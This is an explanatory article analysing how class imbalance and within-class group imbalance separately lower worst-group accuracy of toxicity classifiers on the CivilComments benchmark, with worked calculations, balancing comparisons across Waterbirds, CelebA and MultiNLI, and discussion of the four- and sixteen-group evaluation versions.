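# Class imbalance and group imbalance as separate causes of poor worst-group accuracy on the CivilComments toxicity benchmark

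## What are class imbalance, group imbalance and worst-group accuracy?

CivilComments is a public collection of reader comments from online news sites, each labelled toxic or non-toxic. Machine learning researchers use it to test text classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples how to label new text. A classifier should be accurate overall and about equally accurate on comments that mention different kinds of people, such as women, Muslims or Black people, but ordinary classifiers are less accurate on some of these comments than on others. Researchers measure this by dividing the comments into groups that share a label and mention the same identity. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, trained a classifier that correctly labelled 92.2% of test comments overall but only 56.0% of those in its worst group.

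One explanation is that the classifier has learned to treat the mention of an identity as a sign of toxicity. A simpler one is that most comments are non-toxic, and a classifier that has seen few toxic ones may miss them no matter whom they mention. These explanations point to two properties of the training data. Class imbalance means that the classes (toxic and non-toxic) contain unequal numbers of examples, and group imbalance means that the groups do. Correcting class imbalance requires only the toxicity labels that any training set for this task already has, while correcting group imbalance also requires labels recording which identities each comment mentions.

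### Where the comments and their labels come from

Civil Comments was a commenting plugin that about 50 English-language news sites used between 2015 and 2017, according to the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library. Readers moderated one another. Before their comment could appear, they had to rate the civility of another user's comment and then reconsider their own, according to Coral's guide to the platform, *Civil Comments*. When the platform closed in 2017, its owners left the public comments in an open archive.

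Jigsaw, a unit of Google that builds tools for online discussion, added the toxicity labels later. As Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) describe in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, crowdworkers rated each comment "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". A comment counts as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable in a way that would drive someone out of the conversation. For part of the collection, raters also used a fixed list to mark which genders, religions, races and other identities the comment referred to. Human raters catch references that a keyword search would miss, such as "same-sex marriage".

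The resulting dataset has 1.8 million comments with toxicity labels, about 450,000 of which also have identity labels. Jigsaw chose some of those 450,000 using models that detect identity content, so that raters would see it often. Identity mentions are therefore probably more common in the benchmark than on the news sites.

Jigsaw published the ratings as fractions, so a toxicity score of 0.7 means that seven in ten raters found the comment toxic. Koh and colleagues converted these fractions to yes-or-no labels by majority vote, both for toxicity and for each identity. They report at least ten raters per comment, while *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023), which uses the same comments, reports that most had up to ten.

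Because labels are decided by majority vote, a comment that six raters in ten found toxic gets the same label as one that all ten did. Borkan and colleagues call toxicity "inherently complex and subjective", and the raters judged each comment without seeing the one it replied to. Some of a classifier's errors are therefore cases where it agrees with the minority of raters. Koh and colleagues note that raters may disagree more often about comments that mention certain identities. If so, part of the gap between groups comes from the labels, and rebalancing the training data would not close that part. Jigsaw has since released the individual judgements of almost 9,000 raters, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, so researchers can check for this disagreement directly.

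### The WILDS benchmark

Most current work uses the version of CivilComments in WILDS, Koh and colleagues' collection of ten datasets for testing models on data whose make-up differs from that of the training data. They took the 448,000 comments with both kinds of label and kept all comments on the same news article in the same set, so that a model cannot benefit from having seen other comments in the discussion. The training set has 269,038 comments, the validation set (held-out data for choosing between models) has 45,180 and the test set has 133,782.

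To account for small groups, they also tripled the size of the original test set and merged rare identity tags into larger ones. For instance, "other religions" combines Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist, atheist and other religious identities. Eight identities remain: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. The tags record whom a comment mentions, not who wrote it, so the benchmark cannot show whether a classifier treats Black and White commenters differently.

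### Classes, spurious attributes and groups

The class is the label that the model has to predict, here toxic or non-toxic. A spurious attribute is a property that correlates with the class in the training data but should not determine it, here the mention of an identity. In the data of Borkan and colleagues, 8% of all comments are toxic, compared with about 14% of those that mention women and 28% of those that mention homosexuality. A model that exploits this correlation will tend to flag harmless comments about gay people.

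A group consists of all examples that share one class and one value of the spurious attribute, as in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). If $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of classes and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of attribute values, the set of groups is $\mathcal{G} = \mathcal{Y} \times \mathcal{A}$. CivilComments has four groups when the attribute is whether a comment mentions any identity. Some researchers instead score the eight identities separately within each class, which makes sixteen groups.

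Groups are defined by class as well as identity to expose errors that overall accuracy on each identity can hide. Koh and colleagues explain that a classifier could be equally accurate on comments about two identities while wrongly flagging harmless comments about one and missing abuse in comments about the other.

It also ties the two imbalances together. Each class contains the same number of groups, so if the classes are unequal in size, the groups cannot all be equal. Class imbalance always brings some group imbalance with it. The part that remains once the classes are equal is within-class group imbalance, and two invented datasets of 1,000 comments show the difference:

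- Suppose that 100 comments are toxic and 900 are not, and that half of each class mentions an identity. The groups have 50, 50, 450 and 450 members. Equalizing the classes equalizes the groups as well, so there is no within-class group imbalance.
- Suppose instead that 500 comments are toxic and 500 are not, but that 400 of the toxic ones mention an identity and only 100 of the others do. There is no class imbalance, yet the mention of an identity is a strong clue to the class.

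Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, express the same separation in a formula. They treat an input $x$ as made up of core features $x_{\text{core}}$, which properly bear on the label, and an attribute $a$. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of class $y$ as a product of three factors:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

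Class imbalance appears in $P(y)$, the frequency of the class, which raises the probability of the common class for every input. The spurious correlation appears in the middle factor, which compares how often the attribute occurs in class $y$ with how often it occurs overall, for the same core features. This factor equals 1 when the attribute is unrelated to the class, and it exceeds 1 for the toxic class when toxic comments mention identities more often. Yang and colleagues also distinguish attribute imbalance, where one value of the attribute is rare in every class. Within-class group imbalance covers both attribute imbalance and the spurious correlation.

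### Worst-group accuracy, and why the average misleads

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization, or ERM. Given $n$ training examples with inputs $x_i$ and labels $y_i$, it looks for the model $f$ with the lowest average loss:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

where the loss $\ell$ measures how wrong each prediction is. Every example counts the same, so a group influences the result in proportion to its size.

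Worst-group accuracy (WGA) is the lowest accuracy that a model reaches on any group:

$$\text{WGA}(f) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of test examples in group $g$, and the bracketed term is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Some papers instead report worst-group error, which is one minus worst-group accuracy.

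Average accuracy weights each group by its share of the test set, which makes it a poor guide on CivilComments. The test set has 133,782 comments, of which 118,558 are non-toxic, according to the counts in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023). A classifier that calls every comment non-toxic therefore has an average accuracy of 88.6%, but its WGA is 0% because it gets every toxic comment wrong. The trained model of Koh and colleagues has an average accuracy of 92.2%, less than four points higher.

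When the groups divide each class completely, as they do with four groups, the accuracy on a class is a weighted average of the accuracies on its groups, so WGA cannot exceed the accuracy on either class. A classifier that catches 60% of toxic comments has a WGA of at most 60%, even if it treats comments about every identity alike. A high WGA is therefore good evidence that a model does not rely on identity mentions, but a low WGA is weak evidence that it does, since a general failure to recognize toxic comments also lowers WGA.

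WGA also depends on the cut-off above which a score counts as toxic. A model could rank every toxic comment above every harmless one and still have a WGA of zero if all its scores fell below the cut-off. Borkan and colleagues had proposed measures that depend only on the ranking. Koh and colleagues replaced them with WGA for simplicity, and because some ranking measures assume that a classifier can use a different cut-off for each identity. They acknowledge that WGA gives equal weight to false alarms and missed toxic comments, which may not suit a real moderation system.

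Worst-group accuracy (WGA) is noisy because it depends on the worst-performing group, and some groups are small. Koh and colleagues averaged five training runs for CivilComments, compared with three for most other datasets. The WGA of their ERM model still had a standard deviation of 3.6 points, so a difference of a point or two between methods means little.

### Class balancing and group balancing

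Class balancing gives every class equal weight in training, and group balancing gives every group equal weight. Either can be done by discarding data, sampling some examples more often or multiplying their loss. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compares both methods with ordinary training (ERM) and with more elaborate methods. Class balancing needs no group labels, but group balancing needs them for every training example, so someone has to mark all the identities in each comment. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) cites the expense of group labels as a reason to look for methods that do without them. Jigsaw paid for identity labels on only a quarter of its comments. Since both classes contain the same number of groups, group balancing also balances the classes. The rise in WGA from ERM to class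 balancing therefore estimates how much class imbalance contributes, and any further rise from class balancing to group balancing estimates the contribution of group imbalance within classes.

### Three datasets for comparison

The papers that study CivilComments usually report results on three other datasets as well, all of which Sagawa and colleagues arranged into groups:

- *Waterbirds* consists of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds; the class is waterbird or landbird, and the spurious attribute is a water or land background.
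- *CelebA* consists of photographs of celebrities; the class is blond or not blond, and the spurious attribute is gender.
- *MultiNLI* consists of sentence pairs; the class is whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and the spurious attribute is a negation word such as "never" in the second sentence.

Sagawa and colleagues found that ERM produced a WGA well below average accuracy on all three datasets, with an average accuracy of 97.3% and a WGA of 60.0% on Waterbirds, 94.8% and 41.1% on CelebA, and 82.5% and 65.7% on MultiNLI. MultiNLI's three classes are almost exactly equal in size, but in only 1,521 of its 206,175 training examples does the second sentence follow from the first and contain a negation. Class imbalance therefore cannot explain the gap on MultiNLI, but it can explain at least part of the gap on CivilComments, where toxic comments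 are much rarer than non-toxic ones.

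## How unequal are the classes and the groups in CivilComments?

In the CivilComments training set, non-toxic comments outnumber toxic ones by almost eight to one, while the groups within each class are much closer in size. Idrissi and colleagues give the counts for the four-group version, which merges the eight identities into one yes-or-no attribute:

| | No identity mentioned | Identity mentioned | Total |
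|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic | 148,186 (55.1%) | 90,337 (33.6%) | 238,523 (88.7%) |
| Toxic | 12,731 (4.7%) | 17,784 (6.6%) | 30,515 (11.3%) |
| Total | 160,917 (59.8%) | 108,121 (40.2%) | 269,038 |

Identity mentions are more common in toxic comments (58%) than in non-toxic ones (38%). Toxic comments make up 16.4% of the comments that mention an identity and 7.9% of the rest. Even the smaller non-toxic group has five times as many comments as the larger toxic group. The test set has nearly the same ratio of non-toxic to toxic comments as the training set, 7.8 to 1.

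### How much of the imbalance comes from the classes

The largest group, non-toxic comments without an identity, is 11.6 times the size of the smallest, toxic comments without one. Part of this ratio reflects the sizes of the two classes, and the rest reflects how each class divides into groups. If $N_y$ is the size of class $y$ and $p(a \mid y)$ is the share of that class with attribute value $a$, a group has $N_y \, p(a \mid y)$ members. The ratio of the largest group $(y, a)$ to the smallest group $(y', a')$ is then a product of two factors:

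$$\frac{n_{\max}}{n_{\min}} = \frac{N_y}{N_{y'}} \cdot \frac{p(a \mid y)}{p(a' \mid y')}$$

The first is the class factor and the second the within-class factor. In CivilComments, the largest group makes up 62% of the non-toxic class and the smallest makes up 42% of the toxic class, so the within-class factor is only 1.5. The other three datasets look very different:

| Dataset | Largest group ÷ smallest group | Class factor | Within-class factor |
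|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 11.6 | 7.8 | 1.5 |
| CelebA | 51.6 | 5.7 | 9.0 |
| Waterbirds | 62.5 | 3.3 | 18.9 |
| MultiNLI | 44.3 | 1 | 44.3 |

CivilComments has the largest class factor of the four datasets and the smallest within-class factor. Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add, so each logarithm's share of the total is a rough measure of that factor's contribution. By this measure, class imbalance accounts for 84% of the gap between the largest and smallest groups in CivilComments, 44% in CelebA, 29% in Waterbirds and none in MultiNLI. MultiNLI's class factor is exactly 1 because its largest and smallest groups belong to the same class, the pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first.

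Idrissi and colleagues list 1,113 landbirds and 3,682 waterbirds in Waterbirds, but the labels are probably swapped, since Liu and colleagues report that waterbirds make up 23% of the training set. A swap would not affect any of the ratios here. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, give the class ratio of CivilComments as 7.85 to 1, slightly above the 7.82 calculated from the published counts.

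### What class balancing leaves behind

The two factors describe only the largest and smallest groups. To see what happens to all four, suppose that each class receives half of the total weight in training while the proportions within each class stay the same. The groups in CivilComments then have these shares:

- non-toxic without an identity: 31%
- non-toxic with an identity: 19%
- toxic without an identity: 21%
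- toxic with an identity: 29%

Group balancing would give each group 25%, and class balancing alone brings every group within about six points of that. The smallest group after class balancing is the non-toxic comments that mention an identity, which was the second largest before. A classifier will wrongly flag these comments if it treats identity mentions as a sign of toxicity.

Class balancing does much less to even out the groups in the other datasets. In CelebA, blond men get 2.9% of the weight and blond women get 47.1%. In Waterbirds, the two groups whose background does not match the bird get about 2.5% each. MultiNLI's classes are already equal, so its smallest group stays at 0.7%.

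The difference is also visible in how much data subsetting would keep. A class-balanced subset cuts every class to the size of the smallest class, and a group-balanced subset cuts every group to the size of the smallest group:

| Dataset | Full training set | Class-balanced subset | Group-balanced subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 269,038 | 61,030 | 50,924 |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 48,534 | 5,548 |
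| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 2,226 | 224 |

Going from class balance to group balance removes another 17% of the data in CivilComments, compared with about 90% in CelebA and Waterbirds. Balancing the classes accounts for most of the data discarded in making a group-balanced subset of CivilComments.

### How strongly identity mentions and toxicity are linked

The odds ratio measures how well the attribute predicts the class, which group sizes do not measure directly. Among training comments that mention an identity, 17,784 are toxic and 90,337 are not, so the odds of toxicity are about 0.20. Among the other comments, 12,731 are toxic and 148,186 are not, so the odds are about 0.09. The ratio of the unrounded odds is 2.3, where 1 would mean that mentioning an identity is unrelated to the class.

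The odds ratio is 15 for blond hair and gender in CelebA and 359 for bird type and background in Waterbirds. MultiNLI has three classes, so it has no single odds ratio, but comparing contradictions with the other two classes combined gives 7.4. The link between class and attribute is therefore weaker in CivilComments than in any of the other three datasets.

Class balancing cannot change the odds ratio. Write $n_{T,1}$ and $n_{T,0}$ for the numbers of toxic comments with and without an identity, and $n_{N,1}$ and $n_{N,0}$ for the non-toxic ones. Class balancing multiplies both toxic groups by one weight, $w_T$, and both non-toxic groups by another, $w_N$. Each weight appears once above the line and once below it, so both cancel:

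$$\frac{(w_T \, n_{T,1})(w_N \, n_{N,0})}{(w_T \, n_{T,0})(w_N \, n_{N,1})} = \frac{n_{T,1} \, n_{N,0}}{n_{T,0} \, n_{N,1}}$$

With subsetting, this holds only on average, because a random subset may have a slightly higher or lower share of identity mentions than the class it comes from. Group balancing makes all four numbers equal, so the odds ratio is 1.

Class balancing leaves the odds ratio at 2.3 but raises the probability of toxicity in both groups. Among comments that mention an identity, the share of the weight on toxic comments rises from 16% to 61%. Among those that don't, it rises from 8% to 40%. Both probabilities were below one half before balancing, and now only the first is above it. A classifier given only whether a comment mentions an identity would therefore do best to label everything non-toxic before balancing, and to label every comment that mentions an identity toxic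 afterwards. A real classifier also uses the rest of the comment, so balancing should affect it much less.

The figure of 2.3 also averages over identities with very different toxicity rates. The rates that Borkan and colleagues found correspond to odds ratios, relative to all comments, of about 4.5 for comments that mention homosexuality and 1.9 for those that mention women. This variation is one reason to score the identities separately.

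### The sixteen-group version

The official WILDS metric scores each of eight demographic identities separately within each class. The resulting sixteen groups overlap, because a comment about Muslim women belongs to both the Muslim and the female group for its class.

Comments that mention none of the eight identities belong to none of the sixteen groups. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026), which uses the WILDS data, makes this explicit by defining each group as the comments with one particular identity present and one particular label. The excluded comments count towards average accuracy but don't affect WGA. They make up about 60% of the test set if it resembles the training set. In the four-group version, these comments form two of the four groups. A model that missed every toxic comment without an identity would have a WGA of 0% on the four groups, but its WGA on the sixteen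 groups would not change.

The overlap also causes problems in training, so researchers may train a model on different groups from the ones they score it on. Group DRO, a method that minimizes the loss of the worst group, is not designed for overlapping groups. Liu and colleagues therefore trained it on the four merged groups and scored it on the sixteen. They report that Koh and colleagues had instead trained it on groups defined only by whether a comment mentions Black people. The WGA of the two models differed by 0.3 points.

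### Why scores from the two versions cannot be compared

The same classifier will usually have a lower WGA on sixteen groups than on four. For example, the ordinarily trained (ERM) model of Liu and colleagues recognized 74.6% of toxic comments that mention Black people but only 57.4% of those that mention Christians, which was its sixteen-group WGA. Its unweighted average over the eight toxic groups was 66%. Merging these eight groups into one would thus raise the lowest accuracy among toxic comments that mention an identity by around nine points, without any change to the model. The exact figure depends on the groups' sizes and overlap, and the four-group WGA also depends on comments that mention no identity.

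Small groups add to the difference. Toxic comments that mention Christians make up 0.9% of the training data, compared with 4.7% for the smallest of the four merged groups. With many small groups, the worst-group accuracy is more likely to come from a group whose accuracy is low by chance.

Published scores differ by about as much as this example suggests. Good methods reach about 80% on four groups. For sixteen groups, *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 58.6% for ERM and between 68.7% and 72.9% for ten of the eleven debiasing methods it compares. A method with 78% on four groups is therefore not necessarily better than one with 72% on sixteen.

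Yang and colleagues appear to use a third arrangement. Their training set has 148,304 examples, far fewer than the 269,038 in WILDS but more than the 108,121 that mention an identity. Dropping the comments that mention no identity and entering each remaining comment once for every identity it mentions would produce a set of about this size. Their ERM model has a WGA of 63.2%. Its average accuracy is 85.4%, according to *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), whereas the ERM model of Koh and colleagues averages 92.2%. Removing the comments that mention no identity from the test set should lower the average, since they are less often toxic and probably easier to classify.

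Gourabathina and colleagues reuse that ERM result as a comparison for their own method, which has a WGA of 71.6% and an average accuracy of 91.4%. Elsewhere in the paper, where they choose models using a single known identity, ERM has a WGA of 48.0% and an average accuracy of 92.3%. The two ERM results probably come from different test sets, so the 8.4-point gain over ERM in the first comparison may not be due to the method alone.

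### Which version did Idrissi and colleagues score?

Idrissi and colleagues compare class balancing with group balancing directly, and other researchers often cite their numbers, so it matters which version of the dataset they used. LaBonte and colleagues list the paper among those that use the four-group version, and the counts that Idrissi and colleagues publish are indeed for four groups, under the label "coarse".

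Their text and scores suggest instead that they used the separate identities for scoring, as Liu and colleagues had done. They write that they consider the coarse version "to train gDRO", their name for group DRO. Their group DRO model has a WGA of 69.9%, exactly the figure that Liu and colleagues report on sixteen groups. Their best method reaches 72.0%, in line with the sixteen-group scores that Jo and colleagues collected and well below the roughly 80% that good methods reach on four groups. Their ERM score of 61.3% is less informative, because an ordinary model could plausibly get that on either version.

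Sixteen groups is therefore the more likely reading, but Idrissi and colleagues never state which groups they scored, and similar numbers are not proof. It is safest to compare their scores only with one another. Differences between their methods are informative whichever groups they used, provided they used the same groups for every method.

### How researchers classify the dataset

Researchers disagree about which kind of problem CivilComments represents. Besides class imbalance, attribute imbalance and spurious correlation, Yang and colleagues distinguish a fourth type of subpopulation shift (a change in the proportions of groups between training and testing): attribute generalization, where a value of the attribute that never occurs in training appears at test time. A dataset can show several types at once. Gourabathina and colleagues use similar terms but assign one type to each dataset,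 and the two classifications rarely agree:

| Dataset | Yang and colleagues | Gourabathina and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | Class imbalance, attribute imbalance | Class imbalance |
| CelebA | Class imbalance, spurious correlation | Attribute imbalance |
| Waterbirds | Class imbalance, attribute imbalance, spurious correlation | Spurious correlation |
| MultiNLI | Attribute imbalance | Spurious correlation |

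Both papers list CivilComments under class imbalance, which fits its class factor of 7.8. But the reason Gourabathina and colleagues give is that some demographic groups are underrepresented and that a model may learn to associate group membership with the label. This describes attribute imbalance and spurious correlation, and it would hold even if half of all comments were toxic.

Liu and colleagues, by contrast, present CivilComments as a dataset with a spurious correlation, as do Jo and colleagues. Yang and colleagues do not mark it as one. To measure the strength of a spurious correlation they use normalized mutual information, which is 0 when attribute $A$ and class $Y$ are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other:

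$$\frac{2\,I(A;Y)}{H(A) + H(Y)}$$

Here $I(A;Y)$ is the mutual information, the amount that knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the class, and $H$ is the entropy, the uncertainty about each on its own. Applied to the counts of Idrissi and colleagues, the formula gives about 0.02 for CivilComments, 0.04 for MultiNLI, 0.11 for CelebA and 0.67 for Waterbirds. Yang and colleagues mark only CelebA and Waterbirds as having a spurious correlation. Identity mentions and toxicity are only weakly associated in CivilComments, so the disagreement is partly about how strong an association must be to count as a spurious correlation.

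Mutual information also depends on how common the attribute is. In MultiNLI, a negation word is a fairly strong clue to a contradiction, with an odds ratio of 7.4, but only 7% of the sentence pairs contain one. The mutual information is therefore low, because knowing whether a pair contains a negation word does little, on average, to help predict its label. A classifier could still have poor accuracy on the few pairs that contain a negation word but no contradiction.

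Yang and colleagues find attribute imbalance in CivilComments, but it is hard to see in the four-group counts, where 40% of comments mention an identity and 60% do not. It is clearer when each identity is counted separately, because some identities are much rarer than others. The largest group in their sixteen-group version has 31,282 examples and the smallest has 1,003, a ratio of 31. Toxic comments are rare, so the largest group is probably non-toxic and the smallest toxic. In that case, class imbalance accounts for a factor of about 5, because non-toxic comments outnumber toxic ones by about five to one among comments that mention an identity. Imbalance within the classes accounts for the remaining factor of about 6, compared with only 1.5 in the four-group version. The four-group version is therefore close to a pure case of class imbalance, but the sixteen-group version would still have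 a substantial imbalance between identities if the classes were equal.

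## How does each kind of imbalance harm a classifier?

Class imbalance makes a classifier require more evidence before it labels any comment toxic. Within-class group imbalance makes the mention of an identity itself evidence about whether a comment is toxic. Both effects follow from Bayes' rule, so more training data would not remove them.

### A shifted threshold and a tilted boundary

The log-odds of toxicity are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that a comment is toxic to the probability that it is not. A classifier with the lowest possible average error labels a comment toxic when the comment's log-odds are above zero.

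Suppose that a score $x$ captures everything in the wording that properly bears on toxicity, and that $a$ is 1 if the comment mentions an identity and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose also that, within each class, the score is unrelated to identity mentions. Taking logarithms then turns the product in the formula of Yang and colleagues into a sum, with $T$ for toxic and $N$ for non-toxic:

$$\ln\frac{P(T\mid x,a)}{P(N\mid x,a)} = \ln\frac{p(x\mid T)}{p(x\mid N)} + \ln\frac{P(a\mid T)}{P(a\mid N)} + \ln\frac{P(T)}{P(N)}$$

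The last term depends only on the class sizes, so in CivilComments it is $-\ln 7.8$, or about $-2.05$, for every comment. The classifier therefore flags a comment only when the rest of the evidence favours toxicity by more than 7.8 to 1. Class imbalance raises this threshold by the same amount whichever group a comment mentions.

The middle term depends on how each class divides into groups. It is $+0.43$ for comments that mention an identity and $-0.40$ for the others. The difference, 0.83, is the logarithm of the odds ratio (2.3) and the weight the classifier gives to a mention. If the score and the attribute are plotted on separate axes, a classifier that ignores identity has a decision boundary perpendicular to the score axis, and any weight on the attribute tilts that boundary.

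Since class balancing leaves the odds ratio unchanged, it removes only the last term. Group balancing removes both.

### A worked example

As a numerical example, suppose the score is normally distributed with mean 1 for toxic comments and mean $-1$ for non-toxic ones, and standard deviation 1 for both. The first term of the sum is then $2x$.

If only the classes are imbalanced, and identity mentions are equally common in both, the classifier flags a comment when $2x > 2.06$, or when the score exceeds 1.03. This threshold is slightly above the average score of a toxic comment, so the classifier catches only 48.9% of toxic comments. It correctly classifies 97.9% of non-toxic comments, and its average accuracy is 92.3%. With equal classes, the threshold would be zero and the accuracy would be 84.1% on both.

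Now add the identity attribute with the group counts of CivilComments. The log-odds become $2x + 0.83a - 2.45$ without balancing, $2x + 0.83a - 0.40$ with class balancing and $2x$ with group balancing. The accuracies, in per cent, are:

| Group | Unbalanced | Class-balanced | Group-balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic, no identity | 98.7 | 88.5 | 84.1 |
| Non-toxic, identity | 96.5 | 78.4 | 84.1 |
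| Toxic, no identity | 41.0 | 78.8 | 84.1 |
| Toxic, identity | 57.4 | 88.8 | 84.1 |
| Worst group | 41.0 | 78.4 | 84.1 |
| Average, at training proportions | 92.5 | 84.6 | 84.1 |

Class balancing accounts for 37 of the 43 points in worst-group accuracy (WGA) that separate the unbalanced classifier from the group-balanced one. The order of the corrections matters little. Removing the within-class imbalance first would raise WGA from 41.0% to 48.9%, and balancing the classes would then add the other 35 points.

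Before class balancing, the worst group is toxic comments that don't mention an identity, which the classifier fails to flag. Afterward, the worst group is harmless comments that do mention one, which it wrongly flags.

The same calculation with the counts of other datasets gives a different picture:

| Group counts from | Unbalanced WGA | Class-balanced WGA | Group-balanced WGA | Share of the gain due to class balancing |
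|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 41.0% | 78.4% | 84.1% | 87% |
| CelebA | 17.4% | 47.3% | 84.1% | 45% |
| Waterbirds | 14.3% | 31.8% | 84.1% | 25% |

These shares are close to the 84%, 44% and 29% that came from comparing the logarithms of group sizes.

The example assumes that the groups differ only in size and that the classifier knows all the frequencies exactly, so it does not predict how a real classifier will score. The distance between the two score distributions is arbitrary, although the resulting average accuracy of 92.5% is close to the 92.2% of the model that Koh and colleagues trained. Moving the distributions further apart would shrink every effect. If they were centred on 2 and $-2$, class imbalance alone would lower accuracy on toxic comments only from 97.7% to 93.1%. *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification* (2026) derives general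 formulas that link the error rate to the imbalance ratio and to how well the classes separate.

### Why a classifier uses identity at all

In the example, using the identity attribute raises average accuracy from 92.3% to 92.5% but lowers WGA from 48.9% to 41.0%. ERM minimizes average training loss, so it favors the small gain despite the larger drop in WGA. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for regression models, in which relying on a spurious feature can reduce test loss when the test data resemble the training data.

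The tilt can be much more severe when the attribute is a strong clue. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) analyses a model with one core feature and one spurious feature, both normally distributed with standard deviation 1. Their means are $\pm\mu_c$ and $\pm\mu_s$. If a classifier learns only from examples whose attribute agrees with their label, the best linear rule weights the features by $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$. On examples where the attribute disagrees with the label, its accuracy is then

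$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_c^2-\mu_s^2}{\sqrt{\mu_c^2+\mu_s^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. If both means are 1, the classifier gets 92% of the agreeing examples right and only 50% of the others. CivilComments is far from this extreme, since 42% of its toxic comments mention no identity.

Class imbalance can also mislead a classifier through chance correlations. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) considers a yes-or-no feature that is unrelated to the class and present in half of all examples. The probability that it takes the same value in all $n$ examples of the rare class is $2^{1-n}$, or about 0.2% for ten examples. Around two of 1,000 such features would have the same value in all ten toxic comments. With 30,515 toxic comments in the training set, chance cannot explain the general link between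 toxicity and identity mentions, but it could still make rare names or phrases misleading if they occur in only a handful of toxic comments.

### Logit adjustment

If class imbalance only moves the threshold, it should be possible to move it back after training. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, do this by subtracting the logarithm of each class's frequency from the model's score, or logit, for that class:

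$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \; \big[ f_y(x) - \tau \ln P(y) \big]$$

With $\tau = 1$ and the class frequencies of CivilComments, this adds 2.06 to the log-odds of toxicity and cancels the last term of the sum. The adjusted rule picks the class with the highest $P(x \mid y)$, the probability of the comment given the class, regardless of how common each class is. Menon and colleagues show that this rule minimizes the balanced error, the average of the two classes' error rates, if the model's probabilities are accurate. Neural networks are often overconfident, which makes their logits too large for a shift of 2.06 to have its full effect. Increasing $\tau$ can correct for this.

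The adjustment can also go into the training loss. This should give the same result for models with a single best solution, but a neural network may converge to a different solution.

Neither version corrects the tilt, because adding a constant to every comment's log-odds leaves the weight of 0.83 on identity mentions unchanged. Using separate constants for comments that mention an identity and comments that don't would cancel the tilt in the worked example, but a model given only the text would first have to detect the mention.

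### Why discarding data can help

In the worked example, the scores of the two classes overlap, so any classifier has to make errors. But a large neural network can often fit its training data without error. Many boundaries then have zero training error, and class frequencies no longer determine which one the network learns.

Training data are linearly separable if a plane, or its equivalent in higher dimensions, can separate the classes perfectly. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proves that a linear classifier trained on such data with the usual logistic loss converges to the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples. Only those examples determine the boundary's position.

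*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) uses this result to study class imbalance and group imbalance separately. Learning theory normally predicts lower error with more data, so the paper examines why subsetting works. It compares a maximum-margin classifier trained on all the data with one trained on a balanced subset, and finds that whether subsetting helps depends on the tails of the data distribution.

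**Imbalanced classes.** The common class has $p$ examples and the rare class has $m$, with $p$ much larger than $m$. Both classes have the same distribution around different centres. In one dimension, the maximum-margin boundary lies halfway between the closest pair of examples from opposite classes.

If the distribution is normal, a larger sample contains more extreme values. The largest of $n$ draws lies roughly $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ standard deviations from the centre, which is 4.98 for the non-toxic comments in CivilComments and 4.54 for the toxic ones. The common class therefore extends further towards the rare one, and the boundary shifts towards the rare class by half the difference, about 0.2 standard deviations. In a balanced subset, both classes extend equally far, so the boundary returns to the middle.

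A uniform distribution has no tails, so even a moderately large sample covers its whole range, and extra examples of the common class do not extend that range. The boundary stays near the middle with or without balancing, so discarding data to balance the classes does not help.

**Imbalanced groups.** In this case the classes are equal in size, but each has a majority group of $p$ examples whose attribute agrees with the label and a minority group of $m$ examples whose attribute does not. The centres of the two groups in a class are $2\lVert\psi\rVert$ apart along the spurious feature. If the groups are normally distributed, the examples of each fill roughly a ball, and the majority's ball is larger. If its radius exceeds the minority's by at least $2\lVert\psi\rVert$, the majority's ball contains the minority's.

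The minority examples are then never among those closest to the boundary, so they do not affect it. The classifier converges to the one it would have learned from the majority groups alone, which relies on the spurious feature. Group imbalance therefore changes the direction of the boundary, whereas class imbalance changed only its position. A group-balanced subset gives all the balls the same radius, so the minority groups affect the boundary again. With uniform distributions, the classifier ignores the spurious feature even without balancing.

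Applied roughly, this condition implies that complete reliance on the spurious feature is much easier to produce in Waterbirds than in CivilComments. In CivilComments, the radii for toxic comments that do and don't mention an identity differ by only about 0.08 standard deviations. In Waterbirds, the radii for waterbirds on water (1,057 examples) and on land (56 examples) differ by about 0.9 standard deviations.

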